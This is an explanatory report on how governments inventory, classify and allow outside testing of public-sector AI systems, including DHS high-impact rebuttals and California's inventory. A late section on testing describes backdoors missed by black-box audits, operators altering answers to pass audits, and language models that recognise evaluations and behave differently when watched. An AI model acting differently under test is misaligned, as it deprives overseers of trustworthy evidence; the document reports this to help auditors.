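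Systems are often missing from the lists because nobody asked the offices that had them. SBA officials told GAO that they missed the pandemic fraud tool because, until 2024, they had looked for AI only within the office of the chief information officer, which runs the agency's IT. Homeland Security had a similar weakness. Its inspector general found no "formalized process to identify, review, and validate" the data in the department's AI reporting, as quoted in Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. The inspector general told the department's component agencies to apply the department-wide process for finding and tracking AI uses, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds*.

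This cause probably makes risky systems more likely to be missing. An IT office knows about coding assistants and network security, while the offices that pay out loans or benefits are more likely to buy the software that scores applicants. For example, the seven uses SBA listed seem to have been in IT operations and cybersecurity, and the systems it is known to have missed include two meant to detect fraud by borrowers. SBA is only one small agency, but larger agencies divide their work in much the same way.

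Staff turnover works differently because it can hide an agency's entire inventory from testers. By the time GAO asked about SBA's missing 2024 inventory, the staff responsible had left without documenting their main decisions. In February 2026, officials were still working out who should take over. Losing a whole inventory omits harmless and dangerous systems alike, so turnover does not obviously make either kind more likely to be missing. GAO recommended written procedures and defined roles, and still lists that recommendation as open.

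Officials may also not realise that something counts as AI. Most people would recognise a chatbot, but a simple statistical model inside ten-year-old case-management software may look like another field on the screen. If that model learned its weights from past cases, it belongs in the US inventory. Officials could overlook spam filters for the same reason, but old scoring models seem especially easy to miss, and some affect who gets investigated. Nobody has measured how often this happens. In the Dutch survey, a few bodies were unsure whether they used systems that the EU's AI Act prohibits, which suggests that some organisations know little about their own software.

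Of the reasons systems are missing from the lists, secrecy has the clearest connection with risk. FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the Justice Department acknowledged its 2025 inventory was incomplete because it had withheld some information under legal and policy restrictions. Agencies have little reason to hide a meeting scheduler but may have a strong reason to hide an investigative tool that could lead to someone's arrest. Still, law enforcement made up 62 percent of the deployed uses that the department did list, so not all such tools are hidden.

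When systems are listed late, the lists miss the newest ones, whose faults have had the least time to emerge. Mobile Fortify and the translation tool were both high-impact, but these two cases don't show that high-impact systems are generally listed later than others, because reporters and campaigners watch immigration enforcement closely. A late entry for a storage-room catalogue would probably go unnoticed.

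In countries where only systems with a significant impact must be registered, an agency can also keep a system off the list by rating it low-risk. The Dutch auditors saw an incentive to do this, because a low rating avoids the AI Act's stricter requirements. Szabó disagreed, pointing out that regulators will be able to impose sanctions for wrong ratings.

### Estimating the number from two lists

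Outsiders rarely get an agency's internal list, but they can estimate how many systems are missing with a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then later catch a second batch. If 60 percent of the second batch have marks, the biologists infer that they marked about 60 percent of the fish in the lake. Statisticians call this capture-recapture, or two-list estimation when the "catches" are lists.

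For AI systems, the official inventory is the first catch. The second is a list that outsiders compile from other sources. The formula is:

N = n1 × n2 / m

N is the estimated number of systems in existence, n1 is the number on the official list, n2 is the number on the outsiders' list, and m is the number on both.

In a hypothetical case, a state government lists 60 AI systems. A university team searches contracts, records requests and press reports without consulting the official list, and finds 40. Of these, 24 are also on the official list. The team therefore estimates that 60 × 40 / 24 = 100 systems exist.

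The reasoning is the same as with the fish. The official list contains 24 of the 40 systems the team found, or 60 percent. If it also contains 60 percent of the systems the team did not find, its 60 entries are 60 percent of the total, so the total is 100.

| | On the team's list | Not on the team's list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the official list | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Not on the official list | 16 | about 24 | about 40 |
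| Total | 40 | about 60 | about 100 |

The team has seen 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 different systems. It estimates that another 24 exist, but the method doesn't show what they do or who runs them. The team can add the 16 unlisted systems it found to its sampling frame, which would raise coverage from 60 to about 76 percent.

With small lists the basic formula tends to run a little high, and if the lists have no system in common it requires dividing by zero. The statistician Douglas Chapman's correction deals with both problems:

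N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here it gives 61 × 41 / 25 − 1 = 99, so the correction hardly matters. It matters more when there are only two or three matches.

Chance alone makes the estimate uncertain, because a slightly different search would have produced a different number of matches. The usual formula for the variance of Chapman's estimate is:

(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − m)(n2 − m) / [(m + 1)² (m + 2)]

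With these figures, the variance is about 89. The standard error is its square root, 9.4, so the approximate 95 percent range is 81 to 117 systems. The official list could therefore cover anywhere from about 51 to 74 percent of systems. The team can fairly say that the list misses a substantial share of systems, but it should report "60 percent" only as an estimate.

### When both lists favour the same systems

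The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change a system's chance of being on the other. This is often untrue for government AI. A well-known public chatbot will probably be in the inventory, the contract records and the newspapers, while a small fraud model that an agency built itself may be in none of them.

Suppose the team's two lists are the same length as before but have 32 systems in common instead of 24. The estimate falls to 60 × 40 / 32 = 75, and coverage appears to be 80 percent. That would be correct if the lists were independent. But the same numbers could come from a government with 100 systems, half of them easy to find and half hard:

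| Kind of system | In existence | On the official list | On the team's list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 50 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Hard to find | 50 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 40 | 32 |

The team found mostly systems that the government had already listed, so the official list looked more complete than it was. The estimate is 25 systems too low. It would also be too low for a much larger government with the same mixture of systems, because longer lists reduce the error from chance but not the error from this overlap.

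If the team can tell the two kinds of system apart, it can estimate each separately. It gets 50 × 30 / 30 = 50 for the easy group and 10 × 10 / 2 = 50 for the hard group, for the correct total of 100. In practice, it might separate public websites from enforcement tools, or purchased systems from those built in-house. But the estimate for the hard group depends on only two matches, and one more match would lower it from 50 to 33.

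The estimate can also be too high. Journalists and litigants often look specifically for systems that an agency has not disclosed, so their lists may have too few entries in common with the inventory. If the team had searched this way and found only 16 matches, the formula would have given 150 systems. To avoid this, whoever compiles the second list should record every AI system they find, including those they know the agency has published.

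Contract records are a good starting point because agencies usually create them for reasons unrelated to AI reporting. For example, the AI inventory did not include the SBA pilot, but a search of contracts could have found it because federal contracting documents called it "SBA Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp". Contracts miss systems that an agency builds itself, though, and a secret tool may be missing from both the contracts and the inventory. When both lists can miss the same systems, the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

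An auditor with legal powers could get a better estimate by drawing 20 of an agency's offices at random, going through all the software they use, and checking how much of the AI appears in the inventory. Because the offices are drawn at random, a system's visibility to the press would not affect its chance of being in the sample. The Dutch auditors did part of this by asking public bodies directly, but they chose the bodies by judgement and relied on self-reported answers. Outsiders without such powers can add a third list and check whether some pairs of lists overlap more than they would if the lists were independent, but they still can't detect systems that have no chance of appearing on any of the three.

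### Matching errors and mismatched lists

The calculation also depends on recognising when two entries refer to the same system. Agencies and suppliers often use different names, and federal agencies can delete the identification numbers that would help. In the invented case with 24 true matches, missing four of them would raise the estimate from 100 to 120 and make the official list look less complete than it is. Adding four false matches would bring the total to 28, which would lower the estimate to 86 and make the list look more complete than it is.

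Both lists also need to use the same unit. Homeland Security counts uses, so it lists Mobile Fortify separately for ICE and CBP, while a press report would probably treat it as one app. The team should enter it twice on both lists if it is counting uses, or once on both if it is counting software products.

Some pairs will remain doubtful. The team could sort its matches into certain and possible ones, then run the calculation with and without the possible ones. With 20 certain matches and eight possible ones, the estimate would range from 86 systems if all the possible matches are real to 120 if none are. This range does not include the uncertainty due to chance, so a reader needs to see both.

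Finally, the team should remove from its own list any system that the official list was never supposed to contain, such as software that follows only hand-written rules, and any system that agencies retired before the inventory date. If five of the team's 40 systems are removed and none of them is on the official list, the estimate drops from 100 to 60 × 35 / 24 = 87.5. Coverage rises from 60 to 69 percent because those five systems no longer count as missing from the official list.

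## Systems described wrongly

A system that appears on a public list can still escape testing if its entry is wrong. In the example of the ministry with ten systems, the university team passed over a faulty fraud score because the register called it a tool for checking data quality. Testers who work from US inventories depend on the agency's own description of whether a system is AI, what stage it has reached, how risky it is, and what it does. Outsiders have found errors in these descriptions or reasons to dispute them.

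### What auditors found and what has improved

In December 2023, GAO published a review of the inventories of AI uses that large civilian agencies had drawn up for fiscal year 2022. Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 uses, and 15 of the 20 inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. Some lacked the stage of development, for example. The 15 include any inventory with at least one fault, so a few blank fields could be enough. But a missing stage was a serious gap for anyone choosing systems to test, because only about 200 of the 1,200 uses, or one in six, were in operation.

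Two of the inventories also contained uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. In February 2024, GAO reported that Homeland Security had listed two AI uses in cybersecurity, one of which was not AI, according to the department's officials. The department reviewed entries before adding them but did not check whether they were AI. A tester who chose that entry would have tested ordinary software.

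An agency can also make the opposite error and take a system off the list because it has decided, perhaps wrongly, that the system isn't AI. Shah (2025), in *Five Findings from an Analysis*, reported that Homeland Security had marked some uses as retired because they had ended, and others only because it had concluded that they were not AI. Most testers would skip anything marked as retired, including software that officials still use every day. Shah, who runs the campaign group Just Futures Law, also found contract numbers that matched no procurement order, which would make it harder to compare an inventory with contract records.

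Homeland Security has since tightened its inventory checks. Under guidance from October 2024, each part of the department has an inventory manager who is responsible for the accuracy of its entries and must consult people who know the technology and how staff use it. A department-wide lead then reviews the entries. GAO accepted these changes and closed its recommendation. In February 2026, GAO found that the department's latest inventory contained the required information.

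A complete inventory can still contain wrong answers. The January 2026 inventory that GAO looked at listed the stage of ICE's translation tool as pre-deployment, although ICE had started using it about seven months earlier.

Other answers are too vague to check. In the entry for the face-recognition app Mobile Fortify, the department answered a question about monitoring for harm with "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", as EconoTimes reported, but gave no results. ICE also stated in the entry that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models. A tester who wants to know how often the app misidentifies people would have to ask CBP, which runs the models.

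An earlier inventory had a similar problem. According to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, CBP pasted the same paragraph into every entry for a use that affected rights or safety, except where it had asked for more time to comply. It said that CBP had identified and mitigated the risks, and that the details might be sensitive. CBP used this paragraph even for CBP One, a phone app for asylum seekers, although the department had already published a detailed privacy assessment of the app.

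### The test for high-impact AI

A system's risk level probably affects whether it is chosen more than any other part of its description, because a tester who can run only a few tests will naturally start with the systems labelled high-impact. OMB defined that label in its 2025 memo, M-25-21. It applies when a system's output is "a principal basis" for an agency decision or action that affects rights or safety in a legal, binding, material or otherwise significant way. An agency therefore has to judge how much a decision depends on the output and how much the decision matters.

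Just Security argues from the word "a" that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor in a decision, not the main one, and that Homeland Security has applied the test more narrowly. The memo does not define the phrase. It does state that AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency cannot conclude that a system is not high-impact just because an official makes the final decision.

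The memo also lists 15 categories of AI use that are presumed high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects, tracking vehicles in public places over time, assessing the risk posed by visa applicants, detecting benefit fraud and screening job applicants. An agency can rebut the presumption if one of its officials explains in writing to the chief AI officer why a particular use does not meet the definition. The inventory then lists the use as "presumed high-impact but determined not".

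OMB worded the presumption to cover AI in these categories "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision, which is already half of the test. This weakens the presumption, because an agency that thinks its tool is only an aid can argue that the presumption never applied.

When an agency rebuts the presumption, the following duties fall away:

- testing the AI before deployment
- writing an impact assessment and having someone outside the development team review it
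- monitoring the AI for harm once it is in use
- training the staff who operate it
- providing human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- offering affected people a human review and a chance to appeal
- giving users and the public a way to comment.

The agency also no longer has to stop using the AI if it fails to meet these requirements, and it can leave the inventory's nine risk fields blank. An outside tester therefore does not get the documents that would have shown what the agency had checked and what worried it.

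M-25-21 still requires agencies to publish a summary of each such determination and the reason for it, as far as the law and government policy allow. But OMB's instructions for the 2025 inventory explain how to publish summaries of waivers and do not mention summaries of these determinations. The inventory also has no field for the reason, so agencies that give one have to put it somewhere else.

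Even when a system is correctly labeled high-impact, a chief AI officer can waive the safeguards for a particular use after a written risk assessment. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reported that the Department of Homeland Security's new directive lets its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, even the bans on certain uses. OMB's conditions still apply to the department, but this waiver power weakens the directive's own rules.

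### When a human reviews the output

Homeland Security has often rebutted the presumption. In the department's January 2026 inventory, FedScoop counted 51 active high-impact uses, 108 that were not high-impact, and 46 that the department had presumed high-impact but determined were not. That is nearly one rebuttal for each high-impact use. All other agencies had 394 high-impact uses and 64 rebuttals, or about one rebuttal for every six, based on subtracting Homeland Security's figures from the government-wide totals of 445 and 110. The comparison is rough because the government-wide totals may include inactive uses. Homeland Security also does a lot of policing and border control, so more of its minor tools will fall into the presumed categories.

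For most of the 46, the department reasoned that the AI only supports a decision. It applied this reasoning to ELITE (Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting for Enforcement), which Palantir supplies to ICE. According to the inventory entry, ELITE uses generative AI to extract information from documents such as criminal records and warrants. The department classified it as not high-impact, saying its outputs "are limited to normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for decisions. It kept this classification in the revised inventory, saying that officers review and validate the leads before they act.

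*The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) describes ELITE as an app that ICE agents use to map potential deportation targets in an area. In its inventory, DHS can describe the extraction of addresses and leave out the map, because M-25-21 applies to the function that relies on AI, not to the whole information system around it. Both descriptions could be accurate, but the narrower one makes the tool look much less risky and would also change the test. A tester who reads "address extraction" might check whether the software garbles street names, while one who knows that officers use it to find people would ask how often an outdated address sends them to the wrong home. The inventory has no field for how often officers reject a lead, which is the most useful fact.

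Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, also criticises the entry for the Autonomous Surveillance Tower, made by the defence company Anduril. The tower detects people, vehicles and animals near the border and alerts agents when it classifies something as a person. The department says the tower is not high-impact because the AI "merely alerts" agents to things it was trained to detect. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go. This seems right, at least for the decision to send someone. An agent who arrives can recognise a false alarm, but nobody reviews what the tower did not flag.

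Froude argues more broadly that people cannot judge an AI output independently once they have seen it. That is too strong to use as a test, because almost any tool whose output an official reads would then be high-impact, and the label would no longer help anyone choose which systems to test. She also writes that the department has declined to classify its immigration enforcement tools as high-impact, which isn't true of Mobile Fortify. Still, a tester could measure how much officials depend on a tool by giving officers the same invented cases with and without the AI's output, or with a deliberately wrong output, and counting how many decisions change. If hardly any do, the department is probably right that the tool is only an aid.

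### The 2026 revision of the Homeland Security inventory

Homeland Security posted its revised inventory in July, more than three months after the deadline for bringing high-impact uses into line with the safeguards. The file was dated 12 June. FedScoop compared it with the January version and described these changes:

| AI use | Run by | Change | Reason reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity | CBP | High-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not" | None |
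| Consular Consolidated Database | Citizenship and Immigration Services | The same downgrade | Works as an advanced search; not a principal basis for decisions |
| Answer Engine | Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Raised to high-impact | None |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis | ICE | Back to pilot | None |
| Real-Time Language Translation Services | ICE | Pre-deployment to deployed | None |
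| AskTSA | TSA | Deleted | None |
| FLIR 280 HD | Coast Guard | Retired | None |
| Source code development tool | CBP | Retired | None |
| Hurricane Score | ICE | Retired | None |
| AI-assisted résumé screening | ICE | Retired | None |

The department's reason for downgrading the visa database is open to challenge. Officers screen visa applications with the database, which uses facial recognition to detect fraud. An officer who refuses a visa after a face match might be relying heavily on the software, however the department classifies it. But the department has at least made a claim that outsiders can examine.

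CBP gave no reason for downgrading its identity tool for travellers, and it erased the risk answers it had filled in, which can still be read in saved copies of the January file. Tom Bowman, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told FedScoop that this might be the most troubling entry in the set, because CBP had done the work and then deleted the evidence. OMB requires those answers only for deployed high-impact uses, so CBP could leave them out once it had changed the label, but the instructions did not require it to delete them.

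ICE's licence-plate tool lost its risk answers when ICE moved it from deployed to pilot, leaving its risk label unchanged. ICE had previously reported that the tool became operational in September 2025. The deleted answers had all read "in-progress", so testers lost little information. The move matters more for safeguards, because OMB does not require all of them for pilots of limited scale and duration. ICE may have cut the tool back to a trial because it had missed the deadline, or it may only have changed how it listed the tool. Outsiders can't tell which, because the inventory has no field for a pilot's size or end date.

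Answer Engine, a screening tool for airport security, was the only use whose risk level went up. TSA filled in the risk answers and reported that the tool had gone live on 11 June, a day before the date on the file. But TSA marked an appeal process as not applicable, and Bowman objected that the tool could lead to someone being refused travel or detained.

The translation entry also became more accurate. ICE named Microsoft Azure as the technology behind the tool and described the risks and what it had done about them. Bowman called this good disclosure, though it came a year late. The department had also changed its view of the risk. In the December 2024 inventory, it had decided that an ICE translation tool then in development did not affect people's rights. This was apparently the same tool. Just Security disagreed at the time, because officers would probably use it to explain rights and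 deadlines to migrants.

Some of the retired entries came too late to help a tester. The January inventory listed the Coast Guard's FLIR 280 HD, which helped find people in distress in the water, as a pilot, but it had been operating since September 2024. A tester who set pilots aside would have missed a working safety system. The Hurricane Score, in use since February 2019, rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. ICE stopped using the résumé tool within about six months of starting it.

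The department may have had a legitimate reason to delete AskTSA instead of marking it as retired. OMB's instructions let agencies remove entries that no longer meet the criteria for inclusion, and an assistant that sorts public queries might belong on the shared list of everyday uses.

### California's high-risk systems

California has had a similar problem on a larger scale. A 2023 law requires the state's technology department to compile an inventory of all high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use or plan to use. The first inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), listed none. Of the 204 agencies the department asked, 198 (97 percent) replied, but the replies included wrong answers.

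The department's next report found six high-risk systems in use, one in development and one abandoned trial, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026). The six systems in use were:

- COMPAS, which assesses prisoners' needs and helps decide on their rehabilitation
- the California Static Risk Assessment, which predicts reoffending
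- a system that recommends responses to parole violations and whether to end someone's parole
- Proctorio, with which California State University supervises exams remotely
- Turnitin's detector of AI-written student work, also at the university
- a Thomson Reuters tool that looks for fraud in unemployment claims.

Some of these systems should have been in the first inventory, as the headline of KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) makes clear. Both the prison department and the unemployment agency had replied to the first survey. According to a CalMatters commentary (2026), a records request for the underlying data returned one spreadsheet, with "no" next to every agency in a column headed "Is ADS used" (ADS stands for automated decision system). The commentary found no sign that the department had inquired further.

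According to HSJ Chronicle's *California Acknowledges Using High-Risk AI Tools*, the department attributed the higher count to its more detailed review and extra questions to agencies. But the department's report describes interviews only with agencies that had declared a high-risk system. Ten agencies did so at some point, and six of them later withdrew their answers. The other 165 agencies that returned the survey never declared one. The interviews could therefore correct ratings that were too high, but not ratings that were too low. Each agency also made the final decision about its own answers.

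Some of the withdrawals were probably right. One concerned an AI tool that the state's finance department used for legislative analysis. Such a tool seems unlikely to directly affect anyone's access to housing, work or health care.

California's definition is wider than the federal one because it covers systems that "assist or replace" human decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. COMPAS qualifies even though prison staff can override it and are taught never to treat the score as the sole factor. Under Homeland Security's reading of "principal basis", that human review might have been enough to avoid the high-impact label. Agencies could still make a similar argument in California, because the state's technology department asked them whether officials used an output immediately or as part of a longer review.

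A broad definition is of limited use if nobody checks the agencies' answers. It would have covered the prison and unemployment systems from the start, but the agencies still left them out.

### Incentives and honest downgrades

The agency that rates a system usually also has to do the extra work if the rating is high, which gives it an incentive to rate the system too low. The Dutch auditors saw this incentive in their survey. In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*, its vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, called for outside oversight of how public bodies rate their systems. The bodies also told the auditors that they had not weighed the benefits against the risks for more than half of their AI systems, so many of the low ratings may come from a lack of thought rather than a calculation. The auditors did not rate the systems again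 themselves, so they could not tell how often bodies under-classify.

US agencies face the same incentive, since writing a determination takes much less work than applying seven safeguards. They also face some pressure the other way, because a chief AI officer can overturn a determination at any time and OMB can ask to see it. Inspectors general can object as well, as one did over the Small Business Administration's unlisted fraud pilot. Even so, FedScoop reported substantial differences between agencies in the high-impact uses they disclosed.

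Agencies also have a reasonable case for downgrading some systems. OMB's categories depend largely on the setting in which an agency uses AI, so they include tools that aren't used to make decisions about anyone. For example, a police agency might use face matching to find duplicate photographs in its own archive so that staff can delete them. M-25-21 lists biometric identification in law enforcement among the presumed categories, but no one is stopped, charged or refused anything because of this tool. An impact assessment and an appeal process for it would take staff time away from riskier systems. The memo also tells agencies to keep safeguards proportionate to the risk.

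Worked examples can make these judgements more consistent. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* applies the high-impact test to common hiring uses in a table, so an agency that reaches a different conclusion about a similar tool can be asked to explain why. It also repeats the rule that agencies must treat hiring tools in the presumed categories as high-impact unless an official documents why the definition does not apply.

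Without a written reason, outsiders cannot tell the duplicate-photo tool from a system an agency has downgraded to avoid work. Both would have the same label and the same empty risk fields, and anyone who picked only from high-impact uses would miss both. Sometimes an agency has no reason on file. According to EconoTimes, Homeland Security's inspector general found 66 AI uses that the department had listed in its internal inventory but left out of its public one without formal justification.

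A useful reason would state what the AI produces, who acts on that output, what other evidence they look at, how often they depart from the output, and what happens to someone if it is wrong. The police agency could include all of this in a short paragraph. The published reason for ELITE describes the output and, in the revised inventory, the officers' review, but gives no figure for how often officers reject a lead. CBP has published none of this information for the travellers' identity tool.

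## What the law lets a tester see

An outsider can learn from an accurate inventory entry that a system exists and roughly what it does, which is enough to ask for more but not to run a test. A tester may also be able to read the system's documents, send it inputs, see its logs, have a copy of its code or the trained model, or use the data it runs on. The law treats these levels of access separately, so someone with a right to the documents often has no right to try the system. Two teams that both say they "tested" a fraud score may therefore have done very different things.

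### Reading documents and sending inputs

A tester can use documents to decide what to test. According to Mackler, ICE's Hurricane Score took into account how closely ICE was already monitoring a person. If officers put someone under tighter supervision, that person became more likely to get a high score, which could justify even tighter supervision. A tester who knew this could take an invented case, change only the level of monitoring, and see how much the score changed. The documents alone could not show how large the effect was, or whether the version in use still worked as described.

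A tester has *black-box access* when they can send a system inputs and read its outputs but cannot look inside it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this level of access, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system. It also works for any kind of model and lets the tester try situations that have not yet come up.

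Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) agree in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that black-box access is useful, but consider it too weak on its own. There are so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter, and they can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted in a model. Testers also cannot tell whether a chatbot's refusal of a harmful request came from the model or from a filter in front of it, which matters if the agency later changes the filter. Without further assumptions, no finite number of inputs can prove that a system has no fault, so black-box access is better suited to showing that a harm can happen than to showing that a system is safe.

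### When a system answers testers differently

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also says that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. That holds only if the system treats the tester like everyone else. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements in its public ad library, ran the same searches itself, and deleted what came up. As a result, the regulators saw fewer scam advertisements than they otherwise would have.

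Very little cheating may be needed. Suppose a tester sends a fraud score 400 invented claimants, 200 citizens and 200 foreign nationals, and will pass it if the shares it flags differ by no more than five percentage points. It flags 20 citizens (10 percent) and 32 foreigners (16 percent), so it should fail. Godinot and colleagues prove that an operator who wants to pass must change at least this many answers:

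m = (d − ε) × n, rounded up

Here d is the true gap, ε is the largest gap allowed, and n is the size of the smaller group. In this case (d − ε) × n = (0.06 − 0.05) × 200 = 2, so the operator only has to clear two foreign claimants whom the software actually flagged.

The tester can plant check cases whose true result she already knows, perhaps from decisions that real claimants have shared with her. If the operator cannot recognise them, the chance of catching at least one altered answer with k check cases is 1 − (1 − 2/400)^k, or about 10 percent with 20 cases and 39 percent with 100. Godinot and colleagues propose making the operator answer a much larger set of cases, with encryption hiding which ones count. The operator then has to falsify far more answers to be confident of passing, which makes the falsification easier to detect. But the method needs a regulator who can impose it, and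 most outside testers have no such power.

Language models can also change their behaviour without anyone at the agency intending it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model that recognises a test may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it concludes that its actions will have no consequences, so the test can err in either direction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude, both since superseded. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5 percent of the time. But Opus 4.6 mentioned the test unprompted only 2.3 percent of the time, down from 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5, so a tester cannot rely on a chatbot to reveal that it has recognised a test.

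With a small statistical fraud score, only the people who run it can recognise a test. With a chatbot, the tester can make her inputs look more like ordinary use, ideally by copying the style of real conversations, which requires access to the logs.

### Logs, models and data

Logs record what real users sent to a system and what it did in response. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats having the logs and the standing instructions to the model, but not the model itself, as the typical position of an organisation that uses another company's model. Many government agencies are in this position. Logs can contain mistakes that no tester would have thought to provoke. A tester can also compare the logs with her own results to see whether the system behaves the same way in daily use. Logs do not cover situations that have not occurred yet, and a log of fraud scores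 does not show which claimants were honest.

With *white-box access*, the tester has the trained model. She can calculate which small changes to an input would alter the output most, instead of trying changes one at a time. For a face-recognition app, she could adjust the pixels of a photograph so that the software matches it to the wrong person. Casper and colleagues conclude that such attacks find failures more reliably and with less effort, even in systems that outsiders will use only as a black box. Testers can also retrain a model slightly to see whether harmful abilities that its developer tried to remove come back. Journalists who obtained Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model could run invented claimants through it without asking the city each time.

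Partial access can still be useful. A tester who can see the probabilities that a language model assigns to its possible answers can estimate how it tends to behave more accurately than by asking the same question repeatedly, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). A tester who cannot get the model can sometimes develop an attack on a similar open model and then try it on the real one.

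To run software that learned from past cases, a tester needs both the source code and the weights that training produced. The code may show how the agency trained the software without containing those weights. If the software follows hand-written rules instead, the code is more or less the whole system.

A developer can still deceive an auditor who has both the code and the training data. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) compares a developer who edits a finished model by hand to make it look fair with one who trains many models and shows the auditor only the most flattering. An auditor with the code and data can catch the hand-editing, but retraining the model will not expose the cherry-picking, because the chosen model really did come from that code and data. The auditor would have to see the models the developer rejected.

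A tester can use the agency's own data to judge whether a fault matters in practice. With only the model, she can find a combination of answers that produces an absurd score, but she can't tell whether any claimant has ever given those answers. The data lets her count the claimants who have, and check whether postcode is acting as a proxy for ethnicity. But agencies normally confirm fraud only in cases they have investigated, so their records are a poor guide to how many fraudulent claimants the score missed.

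### What auditors can demand

GAO has a general right to agency records, but before it can sue an agency for withholding them, the Comptroller General must send the agency's head a written request, allow 20 days for an answer, and then report the refusal. GAO cannot sue over records of foreign intelligence activities or records that another statute specifically keeps from it. The president or the director of OMB can also block a lawsuit by certifying that a record falls under the freedom-of-information exemptions for deliberation or law enforcement, and that releasing it would substantially impair the government's work.

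A trained model on an agency's server is probably a record in this sense. But the statute does not clearly require the agency to run invented cases through the model, so an audit team that lacks the skills or equipment to do so may still need the agency's help.

Inspectors general have a right to all records available to their agency. That right does not cover a model that the supplier never gave the agency, but inspectors general can also subpoena companies. The heads of a few departments may stop an audit to protect certain sensitive information, but must tell Congress when they do. At Homeland Security, the protected subjects include counterterrorism, ongoing criminal investigations and undercover operations. Some of the department's most contested AI tools could plausibly fall under one of these.

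### When the agency does not have the code

An agency cannot show a tester material that its supplier has withheld from it. Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems* examined the 2024 inventories, which listed 227 systems likely to affect rights or safety. Agencies said they had no access to the source code for at least 105 of them, or about 63 percent of the 167 systems for which they answered the question. They did not answer it for the other 60. For at least 25 systems, agencies reported that no documentation existed on the training and evaluation data.

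These figures come from the early 2024 list, which lacked several departments, including Justice, and they cover some systems that agencies were still buying or developing. An agency without a system's code can still let outsiders test it by sending inputs, but most of the stronger methods require the code. Missing code can also leave basic questions unanswered. The Veterans Health Administration was acquiring software to predict chronic diseases and said it was "unclear how the company obtained the data" from veterans' medical records.

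Suppliers argue that agencies rarely need so much information. The US Chamber of Commerce told OMB that the government should not request specific training data, and Palantir asked for leeway in how suppliers describe risk. The industry prefers scorecards, which summarise a model's data and methods without the details that companies regard as trade secrets. Cari Miller, who co-founded the nonprofit AI Procurement Lab, told Gizmodo that scorecards were "not a bad starting point, but only a starting point". A tester might learn from a scorecard which groups are rare in the training data, but she cannot use it to test how the model behaves.

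Reasonable worry about trade secrets is a better argument for controlling access than for refusing it. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to provide controlled access. A supplier can keep the model on its own servers and let auditors run their methods remotely, or host them in a secure room, as nuclear operators do for international inspectors. Auditors can also develop their tests on a mock version and submit them to run on the real one. Remote access carries some risk because some kinds of output would let an auditor reconstruct the model, so the supplier needs a way to object to particular requests.

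The contract determines all of this for an evaluator the agency hires, and the agency can pass on only the access it has. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that outsiders' access to the most advanced AI systems mostly depends on what developers choose to allow. An agency has the most leverage before it signs the contract, when it can require the supplier to permit outside tests, provide a safe copy, and let the evaluator publish. Under President Biden, OMB told agencies to use their contracts to secure the information they needed about models. An agency that seeks these terms later may have to pay for them or wait for renewal.

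### Freedom-of-information requests

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a US federal agency's existing records without giving a reason. It does not oblige the agency to run a test or write anything new. Of its nine exemptions, these probably matter most to a tester:

| Exemption | What it protects | What a tester may lose |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information | Source code, model weights, the supplier's own test results |
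| 5 | Internal deliberation before a decision, and legally privileged material | Draft impact assessments, staff warnings about a system |
| 7(E) | Law-enforcement techniques, procedures and guidelines | Match thresholds, factors in a risk score, instructions to officers |

Exemption 4 became easier to use in 2019, when the Supreme Court decided *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Many courts had required proof that disclosure would probably cause a company substantial competitive harm. The Court dropped that requirement. It held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy, conditions that most suppliers can say their code meets.

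Exemption 5 does not generally protect an agency's final decisions, so a request for the signed impact assessment has a better chance than one for the drafts, although the drafts might reveal more about what worried the staff. Exemption 7(E) gives agencies more room to withhold records about police and immigration tools, where they can argue that publishing a threshold would help people evade it. Agencies must still release the parts of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt ones.

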